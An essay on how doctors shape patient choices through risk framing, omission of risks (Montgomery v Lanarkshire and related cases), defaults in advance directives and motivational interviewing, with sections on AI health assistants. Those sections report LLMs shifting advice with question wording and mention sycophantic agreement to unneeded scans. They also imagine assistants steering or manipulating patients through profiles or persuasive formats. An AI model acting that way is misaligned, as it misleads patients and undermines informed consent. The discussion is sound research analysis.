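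Swindell and colleagues' point that doctors cannot avoid influencing patients also applies here, because no frame is neutral. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie offered a different defence in 2006, arguing that a speaker's choice of frame often carries information, such as whether she thinks an outcome is better or worse than one might expect. A patient who responds to "90 survive" may therefore be picking up an implicit recommendation, and it is sensible to do so when the speaker knows more than he does. But a doctor who wants to recommend surgery can say so openly, and then the patient can ask why.

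People usually respond to the claim that no frame is neutral by saying that doctors can show both frames and give absolute risks with the same denominator for benefits and harms. For example, of 100 people who have surgery, 90 survive the treatment and 10 die. Of 1,000 women who have mammograms, one avoids a death from breast cancer and 100 have a false alarm. Developers of patient decision aids, which set out treatment or screening options, have turned ideas like these into standards.

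Even when patients see both survival and mortality figures, the amount of detail can affect their choice. In a later experiment with similar lung-cancer data, patients chose as though they had seen only mortality figures when both sets of figures covered three points in time, but as though they had seen only survival figures when both sets covered six.

The reply can still hold despite this result, because a doctor doesn't need a perfectly neutral frame, only a reason for her choice that she could tell the patient. She couldn't justify a frame to the patient by saying that it makes people more likely to agree, but she could say that people understand it better, which the evidence for frequencies and against the cumulative death figures supports.

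### How wording changes a model's advice

Frames can influence AI health assistants as well as patients. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 240 scenarios, 60 each about health, money, careers and legal disputes. In one, a user is considering a doctor-recommended treatment for a chronic condition. In one version, the treatment has a 60% chance of leading to a positive health outcome, and in another, it has a 40% chance of not leading to one. Both end by asking what the user should do. The researchers varied the chance of success from 20% to 80%, and seven models answered yes, no or uncertain.

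Switching between the chance of success and the chance of failure changed the models' answers in 32.4% of cases, but turned a yes into a no, or the reverse, in only 0.63%. Most often, a model that was uncertain when given the chance of success answered no when given the chance of failure. GPT-4o-mini changed its answer most often (63.3%) and Qwen3-VL-235B least often (21.6%). The rate was about a third for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 22.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a smaller test on three models, answers disagreed 34.3% of the time when the wording differed and 7.1% when it was the same, so random variation explains little of the effect.

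These scenarios give a model very little information. The treatment scenario does not mention the illness, the side effects or what happens without treatment, so a doctor would probably ask questions before answering. Zhang and colleagues also report no separate figure for health. The pattern is still worrying, because a frightened patient is likely to describe a treatment by its chance of failure, and a model that then advises against it would confirm his fear without any new evidence.

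Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, used the older kind of problem, in which one option has a certain outcome and the other is a gamble. In a disease outbreak that threatens 600 people, for example, the certain option is described either as saving 200 people or as letting 400 die. All six models chose the certain option less often when the outcomes were worded as losses. The drop ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick. Loss wording made the models take more risks in these problems, as it does with people in the classic experiments, whereas in the advice scenarios it made them more reluctant to recommend acting. The direction of a framing effect seems to depend on the task for models as well as for people.

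Chandramouli and Gernand then let the models read up to four cards with more details about the options. GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. Falls like GPT-4.1's are hard to interpret, because most of the details counted against the gamble and so gave the models a separate reason to avoid it.

The six models also answered without a reasoning step, which may have made them more sensitive to wording. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a comparison of 20 models by Luise Ge and colleagues, in which wording affected conversational models but not reasoning models. But reasoning probably doesn't solve the problem completely, since GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are reasoning models and were far from consistent in the advice scenarios.

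Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, tested a setup closer to how a health assistant might work. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials on a treatment and a patient's question about it, phrased either positively ("How effective is X for Y?") or negatively ("How ineffective is X for Y?"). Another model then judged what each answer concluded from the trials.

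Two answers to the same positive question reached the same conclusion 76.2% of the time. When one question was positive and the other negative, agreement fell to 72.0%. Framing therefore had a real but small effect, and the models contradicted themselves far more often for reasons unrelated to it. The gap was wider in four-turn conversations, where agreement fell from 78.4% to 70.7%. In those conversations the user also cited a friend's experience and online testimonials and pressed for agreement, so the wider gap reflects persistence as well as wording. In single questions, plain language made the models no more sensitive to framing than technical language did.

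The effect may have been smaller than in the advice scenarios because the models were given evidence. But the experiments also measured different things, since Yun and colleagues tested how models interpreted a set of trials and Zhang and colleagues tested whether models would recommend an action.

Zhang and colleagues made the advice of the three models they tested more consistent by stating both odds in the question, a 60% chance that the treatment would work and a 40% chance that it would not. The rate at which the models changed their advice fell from 34.2% to 6.7%. Telling the models to disregard the wording lowered it only to 22.8%. Stating both odds resembles the advice to doctors to show both frames, and a developer could build it into a health assistant. More consistent advice is not necessarily better, since a model can give the same bad advice every time.

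### Swayed by a frame, or choosing one

In all three experiments, a frame that someone else chose changed the models' answers. This is a failure of reliability, similar to the sycophancy that made models agree to unneeded scans. It is not manipulation of the user, because the user supplied the frame. A doctor who follows the 2010 advice, by contrast, picks a frame in order to change her patient's mind.

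A model could also quote relative reductions for recommended tests and absolute reductions for unneeded ones, either because its developer instructed it to or because it learned the pattern from health campaigns and advertisements in its training data. None of the three experiments tested this, because the researchers chose the wording and the models only responded to it. To test it, researchers could ask models neutrally worded questions about a mammogram and a full-body CT scan, then record which format each model uses and whether it mentions false positives for both.

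This test would be easier to run on a chatbot than on a doctor. A patient who hears that mammograms cut her risk by 20% can't know that the same doctor quotes absolute figures to the man who wants a scan. An auditor could ask a chatbot about both the mammogram and the scan thousands of times and compare the answers. A developer could also require every answer to give absolute risks with a common denominator, and check that it does. But a company could use the same access to test which format persuades the most users and adopt that one instead.

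## Withholding a risk in Montgomery v Lanarkshire

A doctor can also influence a patient's choice by not mentioning a risk. The UK Supreme Court ruled on such a case in 2015. The obstetrician had not mentioned the risk partly because she expected the facts to change her patient's mind.

### What the obstetrician left out

Nadine Montgomery was expecting her first baby in 1999. She was just over five feet tall and had insulin-dependent diabetes, which tends to produce large babies with broad shoulders. In a vaginal birth, the head may come out while the shoulders stick, an emergency called shoulder dystocia. In the leading judgment in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, Kerr and Reed (2015) put the risk at 9–10% for diabetic mothers. When it happens, 11% of mothers bleed heavily after the birth and 3.8% suffer the most severe kind of tear. The risks to the baby were much smaller, at about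 1 in 500 for nerve damage to the arm and less than 1 in 1,000 for cerebral palsy or death from a trapped umbilical cord.

Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, did not mention shoulder dystocia. She testified that she spent little or no time discussing it with diabetic patients, because she thought the risk of a grave problem for the baby was very small. She also said that if she raised it "then everyone would ask for a caesarean section", which she considered "not in the maternal interests".

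Mrs Montgomery had told McLellan more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. McLellan said she would have explained the risk if Mrs Montgomery had asked about it specifically. Instead, she advised that a vaginal birth was possible and that she would perform a caesarean if difficulties arose. Mrs Montgomery accepted this advice. During the birth the baby's shoulder got stuck, and McLellan took 12 minutes to free him while pressure on the cord deprived him of oxygen. He has cerebral palsy affecting all four limbs and a paralysed arm, injuries that a planned caesarean would have prevented.

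McLellan seems to have meant well, but to the extent that she kept quiet to stop Mrs Montgomery asking for a caesarean, she manipulated her. Her silence also hid a mistake. She had decided to offer a caesarean if she expected the baby to weigh more than 4 kg. Her estimate was 3.9 kg, but that was for 38 weeks, five days before the planned birth. She accepted in court that the correct estimate would have been over 4 kg. If Mrs Montgomery had known why the weight mattered, she might have asked about the estimate.

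### Who decides what matters

Mrs Montgomery lost in both of the Scottish courts that first heard her case. They applied the Bolam test, from a 1957 English case, under which a doctor is not negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper. In *Sidaway* (1985), the House of Lords had largely applied the same test to warnings about risk, although Lord Bridge added that a doctor must answer a patient's specific questions truthfully. The Scottish judges found that Mrs Montgomery had expressed worries but asked no specific questions.

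An expert witness for the health board thought it was reasonable for McLellan not to mention the risk because serious injuries were so rare. He agreed with her that most women would request a caesarean if warned. This shows the weakness of applying the Bolam test to warnings. If enough doctors withhold a risk to keep patients from choosing another treatment, withholding it can become lawful because it is common practice.

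Kerr and Reed rejected the Bolam test for deciding which risks a doctor must disclose. Identifying an operation's risks takes medical skill, but whether to tell the patient about them is not a purely medical question, because her choice also depends on what she values. They thought it perverse to make disclosure depend on the patient's questions, since the patients who know least are the least able to ask. The test would also excuse differences in what doctors disclose that reflect only how much they respect their patients' right to decide.

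Under the new rule, a doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of the material risks of the recommended treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably find it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The reference to the particular patient comes from *Rogers v Whitaker*, a 1992 Australian case about a woman who was already blind in one eye and faced a risk of blindness in the other. A percentage alone can't determine whether a risk is material, because its significance also depends on how the harm would affect the patient's life, how much the patient wants the benefits, and what the alternatives are.

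The Scottish courts had considered only the small risk of grave injury to the baby. Kerr and Reed considered the risk of shoulder dystocia itself, an emergency that had a roughly one-in-ten chance of happening and could also injure the mother. They compared this with a planned caesarean, which carried an extremely small risk for her and almost none for the baby. They had no doubt that McLellan should have discussed both the risk of dystocia and the option of a caesarean.

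The seven judges still had to decide whether a warning would have changed anything, because the Scottish trial judge had found that Mrs Montgomery would have gone ahead with a vaginal birth. They were persuaded otherwise by the obstetrician, McLellan, who had testified that Mrs Montgomery would "no doubt" have requested a caesarean, and all seven found for Mrs Montgomery. A doctor who withholds a risk because it would change her patient's choice has already concluded that the risk matters to the patient, so McLellan's reason for withholding it became the strongest evidence against her.

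Lady Hale, who agreed in a separate opinion, thought McLellan's view of caesareans looked less like a medical judgement than a belief that vaginal birth was morally preferable. Even the 2010 proposal for rebiasing patients would not have allowed McLellan to act on such a belief, because it requires doctors to serve the patient's goals rather than their own.

### Canterbury and McCulloch

An American federal appeals court had adopted a similar rule 43 years earlier. *Canterbury v. Spence* (Robinson, 1972) describes Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old FBI clerk who had a spinal operation for back pain. His surgeon, William Spence, did not tell him that about 1% of such operations lead to paralysis. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence said it was no more serious than any other. The day after surgery, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he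 could not move his legs.

Robinson held that the law, not medical custom, sets the duty to disclose. Most American courts that had considered the question had taken the opposite view. Robinson's court ordered a new trial so that a jury could decide whether Spence was liable.

The American rule protects patients with unusual values less well than the British one. Robinson did not require doctors to disclose whatever the individual patient would find significant, because they could hardly know it. He asked what would matter to a reasonable person in the patient's position, as far as the doctor knew or should have known that position. He also asked whether a prudent person would have refused the operation after a proper warning, because injured patients judge with hindsight. Kerr and Reed instead asked what Mrs Montgomery herself would have done if warned.

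*Montgomery* left open how to decide which alternative treatments are reasonable. The Supreme Court settled this in a case about Neil McCulloch, who died at 39 when fluid around his heart stopped it filling. His cardiologist had not suggested an anti-inflammatory drug such as ibuprofen, because he told her he had no pain and because the diagnosis was uncertain. The expert witnesses disagreed about whether the drug would have been worth giving. Hamblen and Burrows (2023), in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board*, held that the Bolam test determines which alternatives are reasonable. If a doctor, with the support of a responsible body of opinion, considers four of ten possible treatments reasonable, she must explain all four, including those she does not prefer, but need not mention the other six. Ruck Keene (2023), in *Bolam, Bolitho and Informed Consent*, notes that the law is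 the same in England.

The McCulloch family's lawyer argued that this would undermine the patient's right to choose. Hamblen and Burrows replied that the alternative would force doctors to describe treatments they considered unsuitable and would bombard patients with information. Their concern is fair, but the ruling still lets doctors influence patients by omission. A doctor may leave out a treatment even if she knows that other responsible doctors would offer it, and a patient is unlikely to seek a second opinion about a treatment he has never heard of. McLellan could not have relied on this, because no responsible body of doctors denied that a caesarean was a reasonable alternative.

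### When a doctor may keep quiet

Under the therapeutic exception, a doctor may withhold a risk if she reasonably believes that disclosing it would seriously harm the patient's health. Kerr and Reed warned that doctors must not abuse this exception to stop a patient making an informed choice that the doctor thinks is against the patient's interests. A doctor also need not discuss risks with a patient who makes clear that she would rather not hear them, or with an unconscious patient who needs urgent treatment.

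Spence had given two reasons for his silence. He thought that a warning might put patients off surgery they needed, and that it might distress them enough to spoil the result. Robinson accepted that distress could justify silence if it threatened the patient's wellbeing, but he did not accept the fear that the patient would refuse surgery as a justification. There was also no evidence that Canterbury was so fragile that concealment was medically sound.

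As Robinson pointed out, a patient has no claim in negligence if the hidden risk never materialises, so a doctor could withhold it from hundreds of patients before one could sue. Professional rules apply whether or not the patient is injured. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, replaced its guidance on consent in 2020. It kept an exception for withholding information that would cause the patient serious harm, but explained that serious harm means more than becoming upset or refusing treatment. The American Medical Association's Code of Medical Ethics treats withholding information without the patient's knowledge or consent as unacceptable, except in emergencies when the patient cannot decide.

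The American code also restricts placebos, which are treatments with no active ingredient for the patient's condition. A doctor may use one only if the patient has agreed in general terms, though the patient need not know which treatment will be the placebo. The doctor therefore needs permission even for a deception that might make the patient feel better.

### Arguing after disclosure

A doctor who discloses a treatment's risks may still recommend for or against it. Kerr and Reed said that McLellan was responsible for explaining why she thought one option medically preferable, after making sure that her patient knew the considerations for and against each. She could have said that shoulder dystocia happens in about one in ten such births, that staff can usually resolve it with simple manoeuvres, and that she still advised against a caesarean. Mrs Montgomery could then have weighed that advice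 against her own fears.

Neither judgment defines exactly when argument becomes pressure. The GMC guidance of 2008, which Kerr and Reed quoted, allowed doctors to recommend an option but not to "put pressure on the patient to accept their advice". Pressure need not involve threats or even persistence. The trial judge thought Mrs Montgomery would have agreed to a vaginal birth partly because McLellan would have gone on advocating it, and because Mrs Montgomery herself had said she was "not arrogant enough to demand a caesarean section". A patient like her might know every material risk and still give in, much as the man with the kidney stone did.

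### Language models in consent conversations

An AI health assistant could meet part of this standard fairly easily. A developer can instruct it never to omit a risk merely because it might put the user off, and can check its answers for omissions. Models can also produce thorough general information. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT-3.5, now an old model, gave more complete and accurate descriptions of six procedures than surgeons' documentation did.

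But making the information easier to read can weaken it. In a Korean study of consent forms for liver surgery, a model shortened the sentences, but reviewers rated the edited descriptions of risk lower. Koliou and colleagues found that the direct evidence on consent still came from simulations and document analyses, and that none of the document analyses showed that patients understood more or decided better.

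An assistant has a harder time knowing what matters to a particular patient. McLellan had seen Mrs Montgomery every fortnight and knew about her height, her diabetes and her worries. A chatbot may know only what the user types. If a woman asks whether people with diabetes can give birth vaginally, "yes" is true but leaves out what she most needs to hear. An assistant that answers only the question repeats the fault that Kerr and Reed found in *Sidaway*. To avoid this, it would have to ask about her build, her scans and her concerns, and treat a remark that the baby seems too big as a request for information.

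Allen, Levy and Wilkinson argue in *Empowering Patient Autonomy* (2025) that language models could help with this. Patients often hold back questions because they do not want to waste a doctor's time, and they can ask a model as many as they like. A model could also help them work out what a general value, such as independence, implies for a particular treatment. Under the proposal, a doctor first discusses the patient's goals with her. The patient then talks to a clinically validated application, which reports her questions and apparent misunderstandings to the doctor, who follows these up and obtains her consent. Allen and colleagues suggest that more patients might refuse treatment this way, because saying no to a machine carries no social risk. That could have helped a woman who felt it would be arrogant to demand a caesarean.

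Allen and colleagues also recognise that a model might steer patients while helping them clarify their values. The order and wording of its questions could imply how much quality of life a person should give up to live longer. Comparing patients' choices with and without the model would not show whether it had steered them, because patients who understood their options better would also choose differently. They therefore suggest checking whether patients' choices match the values they expressed earlier, whether those choices stay stable, and whether patients can explain them in their own terms. The first check works only if the earlier values did not come from the model's questions, which is a good reason for the doctor to record them before the patient uses the model. These proposals are philosophical, and Allen and colleagues did not test them on patients.

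Some parts of consent still need a clinician. Koliou and colleagues conclude that AI cannot establish whether a patient has capacity or is deciding voluntarily, and that it should not infer the patient's values from demographic data. A model that reads only text may miss signs of distress, so it has little basis for invoking the therapeutic exception. Choosing which alternatives are reasonable, as *McCulloch* requires, also takes clinical judgement about the individual. A chatbot working alone might list every conceivable treatment or omit some without a sound clinical reason.

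Koliou and colleagues describe a British experiment in which participants read about a consent conversation supported by AI. Most (87.6%) judged the consent valid, but only 59.5% were satisfied with it, compared with more than 93% when the researchers attributed the same exchange to a junior doctor or a surgeon. Members of the public cannot settle whether consent is legally valid, but their answers suggest that they want more from the conversation than adequate information.

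Knowing the patient better would not by itself make an assistant safe. Allen and colleagues imagine a model that builds a detailed profile of each patient's preferences and ways of making decisions. The model could use this profile to pick out the risks that matter to the patient, but also to predict which risks would change her mind. McLellan made that prediction about Mrs Montgomery, correctly in the court's view, and used it to decide what not to tell her.

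## Defaults in advance directives

A patient who knows every material fact can still choose differently depending on which box on a form is already marked. Scott Halpern, who co-wrote the 2010 proposal for rebiasing patients, has tested this with advance directives, documents in which people record what treatment they want if they become too ill to decide. Few medical decisions depend more on values. Some people want to live as long as possible, while others would accept a shorter life to avoid pain.

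### The two trials

For *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals* (2013), Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues recruited 132 outpatients with incurable chest diseases and randomly assigned each patient one of three versions of a real, legally valid advance directive. One version already had an X beside comfort care and beside refusing life support, such as a feeding tube. Another had an X beside extending life and accepting life support. The third, a standard form, had nothing marked. Patients who disagreed with an X could cross it out and initial a different option.

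Halpern and others repeated the experiment on a larger scale in *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020), with 515 seriously ill patients, most of whom had cancer, at 20 clinics. They followed the 492 patients in the analysis for a median of 18 months.

| Marked in advance | Chose comfort, 2013 | Chose comfort, 2020 | Chose comfort, 2020, all patients | Median days alive outside hospital, 2020 |
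|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort care | 77% | 63.5% | 33.9% | 554 |
| Nothing | 61% | 49.5% | 28.5% | 486 |
| Extending life | 43% | 37.5% | 22.0% | 550 |

The first two columns of percentages cover only patients who returned a usable form, 94 in 2013 and 264 in 2020. The third column counts patients who returned no form as not choosing comfort. Defaults also affected choices about particular treatments. In 2013, 54% of patients with the comfort form refused a feeding tube, compared with 45% with the standard form and 26% with the life-extending one. *Structuring healthcare advance directives* reports a similar result among Chinese cancer patients, of whom 32.6% chose comfort when the form preselected it and 16.3% when it did not.

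The 2013 forms also differed in the order of the options. The preselected option always came first, and the standard form listed comfort first. The comfort and standard forms therefore differed only in preselection, which had an effect of 16 percentage points. The 18-point difference between the standard and life-extending forms reflects both preselection and order. Both figures are imprecise because each group had only about 30 completed forms.

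After patients in the 2013 study returned their forms, an investigator phoned them, explained the default, read out their choices and asked whether they wanted to change anything. Only 2 of 95 did. One changed only who would make decisions for him, and the other never sent back a new form, so nobody changed a treatment choice. Satisfaction was equally high in all three groups. Halpern and colleagues infer that patients were content to be guided. But a directive in Pennsylvania needs two witnesses or a notary, so patients who wanted a change faced more work than those who said they were happy with their forms.

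The defaults made no detectable difference to later care. The 2020 trial ruled out a large loss of days alive outside hospital with either default, and the groups did not differ in quality of life, admissions, place of death or the cost of hospital care. In *Ethics of Default Options for Advance Directives* (2020), Halpern says the researchers had expected comfort defaults to bring benefits such as better quality of life and lower costs.

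One likely reason is that the defaults changed too few directives. Across all patients, the share choosing comfort was only 12 percentage points higher with the comfort form than with the life-extending form. Even if doctors had followed every directive, they would have treated most patients in the two groups alike. Cloughesy, Campagna and colleagues (2023) suggest another reason. They asked 1,706 people to imagine being a patient or the patient's spouse. People had less confidence in choices made on a form with comfort preselected, and were more likely to override them when the patient was close to death but had a reason to live longer, such as a granddaughter's birth. However, the spouses in this experiment knew about the default, and a real family might not.

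### Why people keep the default

A patient may leave a default X in place because crossing it out is a nuisance or because she doesn't want to think about dying. If so, the form is poor evidence of what she wants. In the 2013 trial, crossing out the X took little physical effort, and 43% of the life-extending group rejected it and chose comfort. It is harder to rule out that some patients kept the X to avoid thinking about the question.

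A patient may also take the X as advice, assuming that her doctors marked the option they think best. Her choice is no less her own for following a recommendation, if someone competent actually made one. In the trials, forms were assigned at random, so nobody had recommended the marked option.

Halpern and colleagues favour a different explanation, that many patients have no settled preference about end-of-life care and construct one when they fill in a form. People rarely face such choices and seldom learn whether they chose well. On this account, the default doesn't override these patients' wishes, because they haven't formed any yet, but a doctor who later treats the form as a considered wish will be mistaken. Halpern and colleagues accept that a structured conversation about values might serve some patients better than a form, though they doubt that everyone has access to clinicians who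 can lead one well.

*Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment that helps to separate these explanations. Carnegie Mellon alumni and *New York Times* readers, aged about 50 on average, completed a hypothetical directive online with either comfort or life extension preselected. Some learned about the defaults beforehand, including that other participants had the opposite one, and the rest learned this only afterwards. Everyone then completed a second form with nothing preselected. The figures below are the average share who chose comfort over each of five treatments, such as dialysis or a ventilator.

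| Form | Comfort default | Life-extending default | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form, without a warning | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 |
| First form, after a warning | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 |
| Second form, for people who learned of the default after the first | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 |

Participants who knew that others had the opposite default had no reason to take their own default as advice. The smaller gap among them suggests that implied advice may account for some but not all of the effect. The effort of changing an answer cannot easily explain the gap on the second form, because everyone had to fill it in afresh. Participants may have wanted to be consistent or may not have bothered to think again, or the first default may have changed how they saw the question.

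The defaults did not change participants' overall goal. More than three-quarters chose comfort whichever form they received. They seem to have known what they wanted in general but been less sure which treatments they would accept. The seriously ill patients in Halpern's trials gave different answers depending on the form, so their goals may have been less settled. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that their own participants, who were highly educated, may have had firmer views.

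### Is a default compatible with consent?

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known case for nudges in *Nudge* (2008). They defend libertarian paternalism, the view that it is acceptable to steer people's choices for their own good if opting out is easy. They argue that people often choose badly by their own standards. Gelfand also quotes them as saying that rejecting nudges is "pointless" because some kind of nudge is often inevitable.

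The comfort form meets the libertarian condition, because patients could cross out the X. It is harder to show that the form benefited them, since they were no better off in the 2020 trial. The X was also avoidable, since the standard form had none. Halpern and colleagues point out that the standard form still has a default of a kind. If a patient marks nothing and later loses capacity, relatives and doctors decide for her, and hospitals tend to extend life. But the standard form does not fill in the patient's answer for her, as the comfort form does.

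In a 2003 article, Sunstein and Thaler suggested several rules of thumb for setting a default, including picking what most people would choose if they had to choose explicitly. Choices on the standard forms give some idea of what that would be. On those forms, 61% of patients in the 2013 trial chose comfort care, as did 49.5% in the 2020 trial and 16.3% of the Chinese patients, so a default that suits most patients in one hospital may suit few in another.

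Cohen applied the idea to consent in *Nudging and informed consent*. According to the reconstruction in *On Nudging and Informed Consent* (Blumenthal-Barby, 2013), he argues that a nudge that exploits a flaw in a patient's reasoning can be acceptable if it doesn't deceive her, and that the resulting preference deserves respect because it is the one she actually has. Cohen also thinks it is better to change the circumstances of a choice than to act on the patient directly. The trials look acceptable by these standards, since patients in the 2013 trial knew that chance would decide which type of form they got, and the researchers changed only the form.

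Blumenthal-Barby co-wrote the 2010 proposal under the name Swindell, but she rejects Cohen's defence. She argues that a doctor can pressure a patient without deceiving her, for example by yelling until she agrees, and that changing a patient's circumstances also acts on the patient. She adds that a preference someone else causes may not be the patient's own, just as one implanted by a neurosurgeon may not be. The neurosurgeon comparison exaggerates the power of an X, which many patients crossed out. But Blumenthal-Barby notes that even philosophers who think an implanted preference could be autonomous require the person to identify with it. A phone call asking whether a patient wants to change anything only weakly tests whether the patient identifies with the preference.

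Ploug and Holm (2015), in *Doctors, Patients, and Nudging in the Clinical Context*, distinguish three positions on how nudging relates to consent and argue that none adequately protects autonomy in the clinic. They accept that nudging can be beneficial, but propose that nudging and informed consent are valuable in different domains. An advance directive seems to belong to the domain of consent, because its authority depends on whether it records what the patient wants. On this view, a hospital could nudge patients to complete a directive, as the nurse in the 2013 trial did with reminder calls, but could not preselect their answers. This division seems sensible. Nearly half of the patients in the 2020 trial never returned a valid form, so nudging patients to complete one could do a lot of good without affecting what they write.

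Moti Gorin and colleagues, including Halpern, argued in 2017 that clinical nudges are often justified. They rejected the usual defence, that nudges help patients get what they really want, and appealed instead to patients' best interests, a standard doctors already use. The trials support rejecting the usual defence, since a nudge can't serve a settled preference if the patient has none. But they don't show that comfort defaults serve patients' interests, and whether comfort or more time is better depends largely on the patient's values. The best-interests defence works better for a treatment almost every patient would want, such as a drug that prevents blood clots after surgery.

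The philosopher Neil Levy has argued that many nudges give people reasons rather than bypassing their reasoning. A default, like a frame, can imply a recommendation, which would make it closer to persuasion than to manipulation. This argument doesn't fit the trials, where the preselected option reflected no one's advice, and participants in the disclosure experiment who knew this still followed it to some extent. It fits better when a hospital deliberately preselects the option its doctors recommend, but the hospital could instead print the recommendation and its reasons on the form.

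### Doctors' views

Doctors also disagree about which nudges are acceptable. In *Pediatric Intensivists' Perspectives on Nudging*, Olive, Wagner and colleagues (2025) sent a survey to 402 children's intensive care doctors, and 132 (33%) completed it. The survey presented four scenarios involving framing, defaults and "saliency" (drawing attention to particular information). Equal numbers of doctors rated negative framing "extremely" permissible and "not at all" permissible.

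The doctors' answers also depended on the case. They were more willing to accept stressing the information against a procedure when a child had a severe brain injury, and stressing the information in favour when the procedure was a tracheostomy, an opening in the neck for breathing. Olive told Kusterbeck that assumptions about disability and quality of life might explain this difference. If so, the doctors were judging a nudge partly by whether they agreed with the choice it encouraged, although the family's values should matter more.

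Doctors may not notice their own nudges. Doctors in the survey reported using defaults less than the other techniques, but Olive and colleagues had often observed defaults in practice. *Nudging in the clinic* describes an experiment in which doctors and patients judged nudges differently, and warns that doctors may underestimate the harm to consent and trust. A doctor's sense that a nudge is harmless is therefore a weak safeguard.

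### Defaults in AI health assistants

A chatbot can influence a choice through the order in which it presents the options, even if it preselects none of them. Like a surgeon, it has to mention one option first. Halpern and colleagues cite survey research in which people tended to favour the first option, and note that *Five Wishes*, a widely used American directive, lists life support first in every scenario. A chatbot that helps someone complete a directive might do the same, even if nobody decided that it should.

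An assistant with access to a clinic's calendar could also book a mammogram and tell the user that she can cancel. Denmark's screening programme already sends women booked appointments, and Ploug, Holm and Brodersen (2012), in *To nudge or not to nudge*, argue that libertarian paternalism cannot justify the programme's influence on women's choices. Booked appointments can increase uptake. In a 2010 experiment by Gretchen Chapman and colleagues, 45% of university employees who were given a flu vaccination appointment they could cancel got vaccinated, compared with 33% of those who had to make their own.

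A subtler equivalent is the preselected next step that chatbots often offer at the end of an answer, such as drafting a message to ask the user's doctor for a statin. The user can accept by typing "yes", while asking whether she needs a statin at all takes more thought.

Some recent evidence on health apps concerns prompts rather than defaults. In 2025, Google researchers published PEARL, a trial that enrolled 13,463 users of the company's Fitbit app. An algorithm learned which of 155 messages about physical activity to send to each user, and when. After one month, users whose messages it chose were taking 296 more steps a day than users who received none, and after two months they were taking 210 more. Few people would object to a prompt to go for a walk, but a company could use the same method to sell subscriptions or fill appointments.

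Manuel Cherep, Pattie Maes and Nikhil Singh reported in 2025 that several language models were much more susceptible than people to default options and other nudges in a decision task. Zhang and colleagues found in 2026 that rewording a question also changes a model's advice. If a user asks an assistant to fill in a hospital's directive for her, it may keep the preselected answers more often than she would. None of these experiments tested whether an assistant's own defaults change patients' decisions about treatment.

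### Does disclosure remove the objection?

The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote that nudges "typically work best in the dark". In 2011, a House of Lords committee worried that full disclosure might make nudges less effective, and thought it was enough if a perceptive person could spot them. The disclosure experiment suggests that disclosure weakens nudges less than the committee feared. Loewenstein and colleagues call this good news, because policymakers can tell people about a default without losing most of its effect.

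This result is less reassuring for patients. A warning should help a patient discount an influence she doesn't want, but in this experiment more than half of the default's effect remained after the warning. Disclosure addresses the complaint that the default is covert, but it doesn't give the patient a reason to choose the preselected option or show that the option fits her goals.

A more specific disclosure might help more. In experiments by Chew (2023), people who learned that a default differed from their own preference reacted against it, and this reaction was associated with more interest in learning how to record their wishes for care. An assistant that knew a user's goals could tell her, for example, that the default on her form is to refuse a ventilator, even though she had said she would accept pain for more time with her family.

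For a choice like that one, leaving the answer blank would be better still. An assistant could ask the user about her goals, wait for her answer, and then make a recommendation and explain it. It could also vary the order of the options between users. The order could still influence each user, but it would not favour the same option every time.

A disclosed default is easier to defend when nearly everyone would want the option and can readily reverse it, as with a reminder to take a prescribed drug. Even then, the user should know who set the default and how they would benefit. Halpern's team hoped that defaults favoring comfort care might lower costs as well as improve patients' lives. An insurer whose assistant preselected comfort care would keep some of any money saved.

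## Motivational interviewing by clinicians and chatbots

The patients in Halpern's trials may have had no settled preference about end-of-life care, whereas a smoker often wants both to quit and to carry on smoking. Motivational interviewing is a counselling method that draws out the person's own reasons for change when they have conflicting wishes like these. The psychologist William Miller first described it in 1983 for people with drinking problems, and later developed it with Stephen Rollnick. Clinicians now also use it for smoking, diet, exercise and medication.

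### A conversation about smoking

Imagine that Tom, a 55-year-old smoker, sees a nurse about a cough. She begins with an open question, one he can't answer with a yes or no: "How do you feel about your smoking these days?" Tom says he knows he ought to stop, but a cigarette is the only break he gets at work. He is ambivalent. His remark about stopping is change talk, meaning anything a person says in favour of changing, while his remark about breaks is sustain talk, which favours carrying on as before.

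The nurse can now reflect either remark, which means repeating it or putting it in other words. If she said "Smoking gives you some peace", Tom would probably describe his stressful job. Instead she says, "Part of you already wants to stop." Tom explains that his daughter is having a baby in June, and that his own father died of lung disease before he could know his grandchildren. The nurse replies, "You want this child to remember you." This is a complex reflection, which adds a meaning the client has not put into words.

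When Tom brings up his breaks again, she acknowledges them but ends with his reason to quit: "You need those breaks, and you want to be around for your grandchild." She asks whether he would like to hear what has helped other people. He says yes, so she describes nicotine patches, tells him the decision is his and asks what he would like to do, if anything. Tom says he might try the patches before June.

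The nurse never told Tom to quit, and every reason for quitting came from him. But she chose which of his remarks to repeat and ask about, to get him to talk more about quitting. Miller and Rollnick (2009) say openly in *Ten Things that Motivational Interviewing Is Not* that the counsellor responds selectively to change talk, and that "people are literally talking themselves into change".

### Influence without argument

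Miller and Rollnick deny that motivational interviewing is a way of tricking people. They say it cannot create motivation in someone who has none, and that it brings out the person's own arguments rather than imposing someone else's. They also limit its use to changes that are in the client's own interest. They think it would be unethical to use it to sell a product, fill beds in a private treatment centre or get someone's consent to take part in research.

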